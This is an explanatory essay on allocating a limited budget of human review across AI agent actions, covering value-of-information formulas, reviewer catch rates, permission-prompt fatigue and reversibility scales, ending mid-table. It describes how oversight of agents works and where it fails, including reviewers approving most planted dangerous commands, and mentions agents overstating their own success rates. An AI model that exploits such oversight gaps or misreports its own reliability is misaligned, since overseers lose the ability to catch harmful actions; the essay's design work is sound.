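# Allocating a fixed budget of human review across thousands of agent decisions

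## Why human review of agent decisions has to be rationed

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. It can run code, call outside services or message other agents, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models, uses a similar definition. Since agents are defined by their ability to act, the natural unit to count is the single action. An agent decision is one action that an agent proposes or takes, such as running a command, sending a payment or changing a permission. In human review, a person looks at an agent decision and lets it stand, stops it or reverses it. An organisation with many agents has far more of these decisions than its people can look at, so it has to ration review, using some rule to choose the few that a person will see. The review budget is the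 reviewer time available in a period, measured in minutes.

Some of the checking has to happen on live decisions. Foster (2026) explains in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that programmers fix the behaviour of an ordinary program in advance, so other people can inspect it, whereas an agent works out its course of action while it runs, from a goal and whatever it observes. There is therefore no course of action to inspect beforehand. Testing helps, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list every sequence of steps an agent might take, and that testing long sequences thoroughly costs more than most organisations can pay.

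### The mismatch of scale

This problem arose first in content moderation. On the web forums of the 2000s, human moderators could read everything. By the spring of 2023, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, according to company figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is four million posts per reviewer per month, which would give someone working 160 hours a month about a seventh of a second for each. Large platforms instead let software settle most posts and send a small share to people.

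Even a single user can set off many agent actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, and a typical session had about four prompts. Experts in the subject set off twelve actions per prompt, compared with about five for novices, so the people best able to judge an agent's actions also had more of them to judge per prompt. These figures exclude runs in which no person is typing, which make up a substantial share of use.

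When a coding agent asks for approval at each step, a developer faces "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions per day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of the prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that people push back when the question is rarer and larger. The comparison is loose, since a plan gives a person more to disagree with than a single command does. Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, also found in its own test that people stop a smaller share of dangerous commands as the prompts pile up.

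Officials who write guidance for agents now mostly accept that nobody can approve every action, and they tie human review to an action's risk and whether it can be undone. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for instance, tells organisations to set checkpoints for human approval, triggered by high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. The EU's AI Act has a broader duty of human oversight (*Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text). People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, override or reverse its output, and stop it, and the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 requires a human check of every case only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration,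 border control and asylum. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duty does not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education or the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so many may fall outside the duty even then.

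### Three moments at which a person can look

A person can review an agent decision before it takes effect, soon afterwards while someone can still undo it, or later in a sample of finished work.

Reviewing a decision before it takes effect can prevent the whole loss. But it takes up the reviewer's time and makes the agent wait, which in a long job delays every later step. Escalating a decision means sending it to a human reviewer instead of letting it proceed or blocking it automatically. Foster describes a good escalation rule as a balance between the burden of interrupting people and the risk of irreversible errors.

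If someone can undo the action, the agent can go ahead and a reviewer can check it within the hour or the day. This works well for an edit to a file whose earlier versions the system keeps, but badly for granting a permission, because an administrator can revoke the permission in seconds and still not undo what its holder did in the meantime. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports reviewing after the fact, but a model made the classification, often without seeing the wider system around the agent, and sampling single calls gives heavy weight to long coding jobs full of small edits.

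Claude Code users seem to move from approving individual actions to watching the agent work as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns in which they interrupt the agent rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a decline in supervision. That is plausible, but people who have turned off approval prompts have few other ways to object, so interruptions might rise even if they were watching less closely, and it isn't clear from the data whether they catch more problems.

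A review of finished work comes too late to prevent a loss in the case being reviewed, though it may limit the damage. Its advantages are that no agent has to wait for it and the organisation can sample the work however it likes, including at random.

### A running example

In a fictional example, a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day. Its three reviewers each spend 300 minutes a day reviewing, so the review budget is 900 minutes a day.

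| Class of decision | Decisions a day | Share harmful | Loss if harmful | Minutes per review | Expected harm a day | Minutes to review all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace edits | 7,000 | 0.5% | $20 | 3 | $700 | 21,000 |
| Customer emails | 2,000 | 1% | $200 | 3 | $4,000 | 6,000 |
| Refunds | 800 | 2% | $500 | 3 | $8,000 | 2,400 |
| Production changes | 180 | 3% | $10,000 | 6 | $54,000 | 1,080 |
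| Permission grants | 20 | 1% | $200,000 | 15 | $40,000 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | | $106,700 | 30,780 |

A workspace edit changes files in the agent's own working area. A production change alters the live systems that customers use, and a permission grant gives a person or program access to something. Expected harm is the probability that a decision is harmful times the loss if it is. One permission grant has an expected harm of 1% of $200,000, or $2,000, while one workspace edit has an expected harm of ten cents. The daily column shows the expected harm per decision times the number of decisions.

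The mix is atypical. Emails alone, which can't be unsent, make up a fifth of the decisions, a far larger irreversible share than in Anthropic's sample. The enormous spread in losses is realistic, though. Anthropic graded the harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0, for something like an overwritten scratch file, to 10, for a leak of a company's entire source code, with deleted rows in a production database at 7.

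Reviewing every decision would take 30,780 minutes a day, about 34 times the budget, and would need 103 reviewers instead of three. If the three reviewed decisions in the order they arrived, they would get through about 292 a day and see, on average, two of the day's 77 harmful ones. Those 292 decisions account for about $3,100 of the $106,700.

The company should probably hire some more reviewers, but hiring enough to review every decision wouldn't be worthwhile. Full review would take 513 hours, and 350 of those would go to workspace edits, where review would prevent at most $700 of harm. That is at most $2 per hour of review, less than any plausible wage. Reviewing only the high-stakes decisions would still exceed the budget. Production changes and permission grants account for 88% of the expected harm, and reviewing all of them would take 1,380 minutes. The company therefore has to choose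 even among the decisions that everyone agrees are important.

A review also prevents less than the full expected harm, because reviewers miss things. The catch rate is the share of reviewed harmful decisions that the reviewer stops. At a catch rate of 50%, reviewing a permission grant prevents only $1,000 of its $2,000 expected harm. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that overseers need. If they are right, a company cannot measure its catch rate once and assume it stays the same.

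### Three uses for the same minutes

The most obvious use of review is to prevent harm from the decision being reviewed. A review also labels that decision as acceptable or harmful, and the system that selects cases can learn from the label. Lykouris and Weng build their model of moderation around these two uses. In their model, the software learns only from posts that people have reviewed, and people review only the posts that the software sends them. If the software stops sending a certain kind of post, it therefore stops learning about that kind, even if its estimate of how harmful those posts are is wrong.

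Reviews can also measure how often agents err, but the estimate depends heavily on which cases are reviewed. At the example company, prevalence, the share of harmful decisions among those a reviewer sees, is 0.77% when decisions are reviewed in arrival order. If the reviewers instead spend their 900 minutes on all 20 permission grants and 100 of the production changes, an average of 3.2 of those 120 decisions are harmful, a prevalence of 2.7%. Reporting that figure as the agents' error rate would overstate it by a factor of about three and a half, and the reviews would provide no information about the emails, refunds and edits that make up 98% of the decisions. An unbiased estimate needs some decisions drawn at random, with known probabilities, from every class.

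The best case to review for one purpose is often a poor choice for another. A permission grant is worth reviewing for the harm it might do. Reviewing a refund that the selecting system cannot confidently classify may do more to improve that system. A random workspace edit is almost certainly fine and has only ten cents at stake, but without reviewing some random edits, nobody knows whether the 0.5% figure for edits is still right. Reviewing 20 of them takes an hour that could go to four permission grants with a combined expected harm of $8,000. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm addresses the same conflict by giving priority to posts chosen for their labels but allowing only one of them in the queue at a time, so that learning does not use up the reviewers' time.

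Timing eases the conflict a little. Only reviews meant to prevent harm have to happen before the action or soon after it, so the company can leave reviews for learning and measurement to quieter hours, though they still draw on the same 900 minutes.

To use those minutes well, an organisation first has to estimate the value of a single review, in loss avoided per minute. That value depends on the catch rate, so it next has to measure what reviewers catch and how volume changes it, then use the results to set how many decisions each reviewer can handle. It then has to choose which decisions to escalate and the order in which reviewers take them while agents wait. Part of the budget has to go to cases picked for learning and measurement. Automated checks can clear or block some decisions before a person sees them, but this changes the share of harmful decisions among those that reach reviewers,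 so the organisation has to revisit its earlier estimates. Finally, it has to test the whole arrangement, for instance by mixing known harmful cases in with the real ones and counting how many of them the reviewers stop.

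## Working out what one review is worth

A review can prevent a loss only if it might change the decision. Decision theory measures this with the value of information, which is the expected result of choosing with the information minus the expected result of the best choice without it. The idea goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that must decide whether to ask their user a question. The agent lists the answers the user might give, finds the best action for each, and averages the expected results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the expected result of acting at once and a penalty for taking the user's time, and asks only if the result is positive.

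This rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. One alternative, asking whenever the agent's confidence fell below a set level, doesn't account for the stakes. That matters in one of the tests, where a wrong guess about an animal loses one point and a wrong medical diagnosis loses ten. The other tasks were choosing flights and shopping online, so the result supports the rule's logic more than its use on dangerous actions.

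Human review of an agent decision has the same form, and the question is whether the decision is harmful. This calculation covers only the case under review and leaves out the later value of its label.

### A reviewer who never errs

Suppose that a sound refund at the example company gains $30, because it keeps a customer, and a harmful one loses $500. Write p for the probability of harm, G for the gain and L for the loss. Allowing the refund earns (1 − p) × G − p × L on average, and blocking it earns nothing. A perfect reviewer lets the sound refunds through and stops the harmful ones, which earns (1 − p) × G. If the company would otherwise have allowed the refund, the review adds p × L, the harm it prevents. If the company would otherwise have blocked it, the review adds (1 − p) × G, the good refunds it rescues. Since the company picks the better default, the general rule is:

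value of a perfect review = the smaller of p × L and (1 − p) × G

If the refund has a 2% chance of being harmful, the expected loss is $10 from allowing it and $29.40 from blocking it. The company should therefore allow it by default, and a perfect review is worth $10. A review is worth most when the two expected losses are equal, at p = G / (G + L). For the refund, that is 30/530, or 5.7%, and the review is worth about $28. Above that probability, the company should block by default. At 10%, allowing the refund would cost $50 on average, but the review is worth only $27, all of it from approving good refunds that would otherwise be blocked. At 90%, the review is worth $3. The refunds most likely to be fraudulent are therefore poor candidates for review, because the company can refuse them without one.

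Lykouris and Weng use the same quantity for content moderation, where they take the loss from leaving a post unreviewed to be the smaller of the expected losses from keeping it and removing it. Moderation systems commonly send reviewers borderline posts, whose expected harm is close to zero on balance. Lykouris and Weng point out that this can waste reviewers' time when some kinds of post have much more variable outcomes than others. Suppose, for example, that a production change gains $1,000 if it is sound and loses $10,000 if it is harmful, and that it has a 3% chance of being harmful. The change gains $670 on average, which is far from borderline, but a perfect review of it is still worth $300, about ten times as much as a review of the most finely balanced refund.

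The rule also qualifies the expected-harm figures in the running example, which equal the value of a perfect review only where allowing is the better default. A permission grant has a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, so allowing it by default is better only if a sound grant is worth more than about $2,020. We assume that it is, perhaps because an engineer can't work without the access. If a sound grant were worth $500, the company should refuse grants unless someone has checked them, and each check would be worth $495, not $2,000.

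### A reviewer who sometimes errs

Real reviewers miss some harmful decisions and stop some sound ones, and they take time. The false-rejection rate is the share of acceptable decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer wrongly stops. Where the default is to allow:

net value = catch rate × p × L − false-rejection rate × (1 − p) × G − cost of time

Suppose a refund has a 2% chance of being harmful, reviewers wrongly reject 3% of good refunds, and a review takes three minutes at $35 an hour, or $1.75. At a catch rate of 70%, the review prevents an average of $7.00 of harm, wrongly stops $0.88 worth of good refunds and costs $1.75, for a gain of about $4.40. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it prevents only $1.36 of harm and loses about $1.30 overall. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 26%, so whether refunds are worth reviewing depends on the measured catch rate.

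The calculation changes when the default is to block, because a careless reviewer releases harmful refunds that the company would have refused. The net value becomes (1 − false-rejection rate) × (1 − p) × G, minus (1 − catch rate) × p × L, minus the cost of time. If a refund has a 10% chance of being harmful, the reviewer who catches 70% still adds about $9.40. The reviewer who catches 13.6% would lose the company almost $19 per refund, so the company would do better to ignore their approvals and keep blocking. Review by the 70% reviewer is worth more than either default when the chance of harm is between about 0.8% and 15%.

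A reviewer's time is worth at least their wage. When there is more worthwhile work than the reviewers can do, a minute spent on one refund is taken from some other decision, so it is worth the loss it would have avoided there.

### Estimating the probability of harm

The probability has to be calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the refunds a system rates at 2% should turn out to be harmful. Ranking refunds in the right order isn't enough, because the formula multiplies the probability by an amount of money. Expected calibration error, a common measure, sorts predictions into bands and averages the gap between each band's average prediction and its actual rate of harm, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the refund was harmful and 0 if not.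 The Brier score is useful for training because reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

An agent's own estimate of its chance of success is a poor starting point. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate this before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Their estimates were best calibrated when they were asked to look for bugs.

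Training on outcomes can improve an agent's confidence estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model state its confidence at every step of a task and rewarded it when that confidence matched the eventual outcome. On simulated household tasks, its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but an error near 12 percentage points would still be far larger than a harm rate of 2%. The trained agent was also better at recognising which tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. If harm works like failure, which it may not, such estimates will be more useful for classes of decisions than for single decisions.

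*Scalable Delphi* (2026) has panels of language models estimate risks, using an approach modeled on the Delphi method of pooling expert opinion. When the panels predicted how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity challenges, a task with known answers, their calibration error was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This is much closer, but the error is still about as large as the harm rates in the running example.

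The company's own reviews are probably a better source, but the rejection rate is not the harm rate. At 2% harmful, the reviewer with a 70% catch rate and a 3% false-rejection rate would reject 4.3% of refunds, and two-thirds of those would be sound. The correction is:

share harmful = (rejection rate − false-rejection rate) / (catch rate − false-rejection rate)

Detecting rare harms takes many reviews. Even if a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 permission grants, the true rate of bad grants could still be as high as 1%. When no errors are found, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number checked. At 20 grants a day, it takes 15 days to reach 300.

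### Estimating the loss

The loss depends on how bad the outcome is and how much of it someone can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) has a scale for reversibility, with a suggested policy for each level.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
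| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi stress that an action's reversibility is different from its severity. In the value formula, the loss from a recoverable action is the cost of recovery plus any damage that occurs before it. Recovery can also do damage. In their tests with text files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits in all eight trials that included such edits.

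Assigning the classes is a matter of judgement. Sufi rated 148 tools with AI suggestions available. Of these ratings, 75 matched the project's draft labels, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. One AI-assisted rater who is also an author can't establish which set is right, but the much larger number of higher ratings suggests that the draft labels may be too lenient.

A policy based on reversibility alone also exceeds a fixed budget. The scale puts any message meant for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. All 2,000 of the example company's daily customer emails would then need approval. Reviewing them would take 6,000 minutes when the budget is 900, although each email has an expected harm of only $2.

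Severity has to be estimated from both the action and the environment where the agent takes it, because a tool's name is a poor guide. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of resetting a database, which is routine in development and can be catastrophic in production.

The estimated loss from a bad action has to be in money, or in another unit where twice the number means twice the loss. When Anthropic had a model score tool calls from 1 to 10 by how much harm could follow if something went wrong, deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 and sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7. That order is sensible, but a company that multiplied these scores by probabilities would treat a bad deployment as about twice as costly as a bad reminder, when the real ratio could easily be in the thousands.

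Very large, rare losses are the hardest to account for. Suppose that 99 in 100 harmful permission grants cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $10.1 million, for an average of $200,000. A company that has seen 20 harmful grants has an 82% chance of having seen only the $100,000 kind, so its records would probably show half the true average. It has to estimate the rest from incidents elsewhere or by working through what an attacker could do with the access. Expected loss also treats a ruinous loss as no worse than many small ones with the same total. A company that one bad grant could bankrupt has good reason to insist on review whatever the formula gives.

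### Harm that appears only in combination

Some decisions are harmless individually but harmful together. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines these as cases where the instruction and each thing the agent sees are harmless alone, but the combination is harmful. For example, one page might note a guest's nut allergy, another might list a dish's ingredients, and a third might assign the dish to the guest. A system that estimates the probability of harm from each page separately would get zero every time, so it would value a review at zero.

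The remedy is to estimate the probability from the whole session, at the last step where someone can still prevent the harm. Waghmare and Sufi tried a simple version on recorded agent runs. Once an agent had read any data, their rule required approval before it could send anything to a destination that wasn't on an approved list. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible, the rule would have paused that action every time, while a rule that only separated reading from writing would have paused it 18 times. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, their rule required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simpler rule. However, the whole improvement came from counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and nobody's data were at risk because the runs were replays. Judging a session also takes a reviewer longer than judging one action, which raises the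 cost of time in the formula.

### Being wrong by a factor of ten

With inputs this uncertain, errors of a factor of ten are quite possible. The table shows how such errors affect the calculation for the refund example. The last column uses the reviewer with a 70% catch rate and a 3% false-rejection rate, and assumes the company acts on the reviewer's verdict.

| Estimate the company uses | Default | Perfect review | Imperfect review, net |
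|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct: 2%, $500 | Allow | $10.00 | $4.37 |
| Probability too low: 0.2% | Allow | $1.00 | −$1.95 |
| Probability too high: 20% | Block | $24.00 | −$8.47 |
| Loss too low: $50 | Allow | $1.00 | −$1.93 |
| Loss too high: $5,000 | Block | $29.40 | −$3.23 |

Underestimating either input cuts the value of a perfect review by a factor of ten. Overestimating either one raises it by a factor of less than three, because the $30 gain caps it. With the imperfect reviewer, all four errors lead the company to stop reviewing refunds. After an underestimate, it approves them all and gives up about $4.40 on each one it could have reviewed. After an overestimate, it refuses them all. This is worse because a refund with a 2% chance of being harmful earns $19.40 on average even without review, so refusing 800 a day loses more than $15,000 a day.

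### Disagreement over what is risky

People may not agree on the inputs in the first place. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or blocked, then had a language model label them again in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The three reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce:

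kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of ratings that match. Chance agreement is the share that would match if the raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If chance agreement were 40%, a kappa of 0.52 would mean 71% of pairs matched.

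The cautious reviewer and the compliance officer agreed fairly well, at 0.71 on the two-rater version of the statistic. The pragmatic reviewer agreed less with both, at 0.42 with the cautious reviewer and 0.47 with the compliance officer, and called 87 actions safe, compared with the cautious reviewer's 45. Turan concludes that there is no single correct label. The experiment is weak evidence about people, though, because the roles build in different attitudes to risk, and Turan chose 93 of the 125 actions because they were ambiguous, disguised or alarming to look at. Human colleagues reviewing ordinary work might agree much more, or differ in other ways. "Is this risky?" also combines probability, loss and tolerance in one question. Asking for the probability and the loss separately would at least show where two reviewers disagree, and the probability can be corrected using later outcomes.

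Turan's second result shows how much the choice of which actions to escalate can depend on the assumed losses. The loss is 0 for letting a safe action run, 5 for letting one run that needed approval, and 50 for letting a blocked one run. Escalating has a loss of 1 for a safe or blocked action and 0 for one that needs approval. With these values, escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss for the language model that screened the actions.

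The penalties make this result nearly inevitable. For an action that is either safe or blocked, escalating carries a penalty of 1, while letting it run carries an expected penalty of 50 times the chance that it belongs in the blocked class. Letting it run is therefore better only if that chance is below 2%, and the screening model could not reach that level of certainty on hard cases. If the penalty for running a blocked action were 5 instead of 50, the cut-off would be 20%. Turan acknowledges that the ratio was a choice and that a less extreme one would change the result.

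The mix of actions matters as much as the ratio. Of the 125 actions, 31 were in the blocked class and 52 needed approval, so escalating everything incurs 73 penalty points and allowing everything incurs 1,810. The example company has 77 harmful decisions among 10,000. If those count as blocked and the rest as safe, escalating everything incurs 10,000 points and allowing everything incurs 3,850, so allowing everything becomes the better policy. A ratio of 50 to 1 is not extreme, since a $500 loss against $1.75 of reviewer time is 286 to 1. A bigger omission is that the table assumes a reviewer who never errs and always has time, although Turan later models reviewers who tire.

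### Asking a person about part of a case

So far the choice has been whether a person reviews the whole case or none of it. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) instead choose which factors of a case a person should judge. An AI system rates every factor, a person rates a fixed number of them, and a statistical model combines the ratings to predict the outcome.

They measure error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The best prediction is then the average outcome given everything known, and the error that remains is the variance around that average. Since the total variance is fixed, the factors worth a person's time are those that explain the most variance beyond what the AI ratings already explain. If the relationships are linear and the same factors go to a person in every case, the value of asking about one factor has a simple closed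 form:

value of asking about a factor = b² × v

Here v is the variance of the part of the person's rating that the AI ratings cannot predict, and b is how much the predicted outcome changes per unit of that part. A factor is worth a person's attention if the AI ratings leave much of the person's rating unpredicted and the unpredicted part matters to the outcome. With b = 2 and v = 0.01, the value is 0.04. With b = 0.5 and v = 0.09, it is about 0.02, so asking about the second factor is less useful even though the AI judges it less reliably. When a person judges several factors, the rule must also include the overlap between them.

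Tan and colleagues tested this by predicting the average reviewer score of about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using ratings of ten factors such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. Asking one language model directly for a score gave an average error of 1.9 points. A statistical model fitted to AI ratings of the ten factors cut the error to about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human rating brought it below 0.55. With AI ratings from two GPT models, two or three human ratings predicted the score as well as all ten did, and they base their claim that 20–30% of the human input is enough on this result. With a Gemini model, whose ratings were less accurate, it took four or five. Requesting human ratings where people were likely to disagree most with the AI worked less well than the variance rule.

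The saving in human effort is less certain than the saving in human ratings. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the ratings from finished reviews, whose writers had presumably read the whole paper, instead of asking reviewers about single factors. Someone asked only about originality might still have to read most of the paper. The method also assumes that the person's ratings are correct, which would not hold for a reviewer who misses most of the harmful cases, and that every factor takes the same time to judge.

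For agent decisions, the idea is most promising where a factor is quick to check. Suppose a reviewer could spend one minute checking whether the customer's evidence matches the refund claim, instead of three minutes on the whole case, and the catch rate fell from 70% to 50%. With false rejections still at 3%, the full review would avoid about $2.00 of loss per minute and the short one about $4.10, before counting wages. The company would do better with short checks if it had enough refunds to fill the time and the catch rate held at 50%.

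## How well reviewers catch errors, and what volume does to them

Whether a one-minute refund check beats a three-minute one depends on catch rates, which a company can't determine from its own records. A harmful refund that a reviewer approves looks like any other approved refund until something goes wrong. Harmful cases are also scarce. Even if the example company's reviewers looked only at high-stakes decisions, they would see about 3.2 harmful ones a day. Measuring a catch rate near 70% to within ten percentage points would take about 80 harmful cases, or 25 days, and would work only if every miss eventually came to light. The most useful studies are therefore those where researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the errors or followed the cases for years, though the results of these studies vary greatly.

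### Dangerous commands in a coding session

To compare people with its automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

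The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

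The testers were poor at catching what the check missed. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked.

With this many testers, chance could move the overall catch rate by only about two points either way. The effect of volume is less certain. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor timed the swap. Even random timing would leave a problem if some sessions were much shorter than others, because only testers who got through 50 prompts could appear in the late group, and they may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also doesn't report the size of the late group. If the group had 100 people, a result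 of 5% would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

Volume can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six of them even early in the session, when they had answered few prompts.

The setting may explain some of that. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it, so a developer with a live database might look harder. But people are often more careful when they know they're being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many real agent mistakes. The true catch rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower. Anthropic also had an interest in a result that favoured its own check. It gives no false-rejection rate for either side of the comparison, even though a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

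If the example company's reviewers performed like these testers, they would be of little use. The 120 high-stakes decisions they can review in a day have a combined expected harm of $70,000. Reviewing them prevents $49,000 of that harm at a catch rate of 70%, $11,900 at 17%, and $3,500 at 5%.

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in real use is much weaker evidence of careless review. At the example company's overall prevalence of 0.77%, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 3% of sound decisions would approve 96.5% of all decisions if they caught 70% of the harmful ones, and 96.9% if they caught only 13.6%. Users' settings are stronger evidence, because many users had evidently decided that the prompts weren't worth answering. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with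 permission prompts bypassed altogether.

### Experts reading mammograms

Radar operators in the 1940s began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, and psychologists have since expected reviewers to get worse the longer they work. This decline in detection during a monitoring task is called a vigilance decrement. Laboratory studies have found it many times, and European rules on airport baggage screening limit continuous viewing because of it.

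A very large trial in English breast screening tested whether readers get worse as they work through a batch. Two experts read every woman's mammograms, normally in the same order, so if both tire, the women at the end of a batch get two tired readers. In *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) planned to have software randomly assign batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders, which would give each woman at least one reader who was still fairly fresh. They made the trial large enough to detect an increase of one detected cancer per 2,000 women.

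*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported that reversing the order for the second reading made no difference to cancer detection. According to HealthManagement (2016), readers recalled 4.14% of women for further tests with opposite orders and 4.17% with the same order, and they disagreed with each other in 3.43% and 3.48% of cases, respectively. But a typical batch had 35 women, less than an hour's reading, so the trial tested only short sessions.

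Many readers went straight from one batch to the next, which let Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, study longer runs of cases without a break. They had records for 1,069,566 women and 360 expert readers, and counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break. They knew which women had a cancer diagnosed in the three years after screening, so they could count misses. Across 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours, they found no significant fall in cancer detection. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because readers recalled fewer healthy women, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Recalls fell in the same way whether readers worked through a batch forwards or backwards, so the order of the women can't explain the fall.

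The study found no significant fall in detection, and its results rule out a collapse like the one among Anthropic's testers, but not a modest decline. For every five further cases, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). At the central estimate, the odds fall by about 4% over 100 cases. At the low end of the interval, they would fall by about a fifth over 200 cases.

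Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, did find a modest decline in Norway, using 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases in a batch, correct detections fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5%, and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000, or 19%. The 5% is very close to the English central estimate, so the two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. However, the Norwegian study did not reverse batches as the English trial did, and radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later.

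Reading two or three hundred mammograms in a row therefore seems to reduce detection little or not at all. Readers may tire sooner on harder material. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study, overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers took more than 50 scans in one batch. Each of those scans has more images than a mammogram. A permission grant that takes 15 minutes to review may be more like an MRI scan than a mammogram.

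High volume could lower the catch rate by tiring reviewers, but it could also do so in other ways. Reviewers may get used to harmless requests and approve requests by habit, become reluctant to object because harmful cases are so rare, or have too little time for each case. These causes need different remedies, since a break helps a tired reviewer but doesn't add time per case.

### When harmful cases are rare

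People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment on this prevalence effect, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). The effect could matter a great deal when people review agent decisions, because few of those decisions are harmful.

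A reviewer can miss more for two quite different reasons. They may have become worse at telling harmful decisions from sound ones, or they may tell them apart as well as ever but demand stronger evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. d′ measures how well a reviewer tells harmful decisions from harmless ones. c is the criterion, and a reviewer with a higher c is more reluctant to object. The table applies both measures to three reviewers checking refunds that each have a 2% chance of being harmful, using the gains, losses and review time from the earlier refund example.

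| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | d′ | c | Net value per refund |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 70% | 3% | 2.4 | 0.7 | $4.40 |
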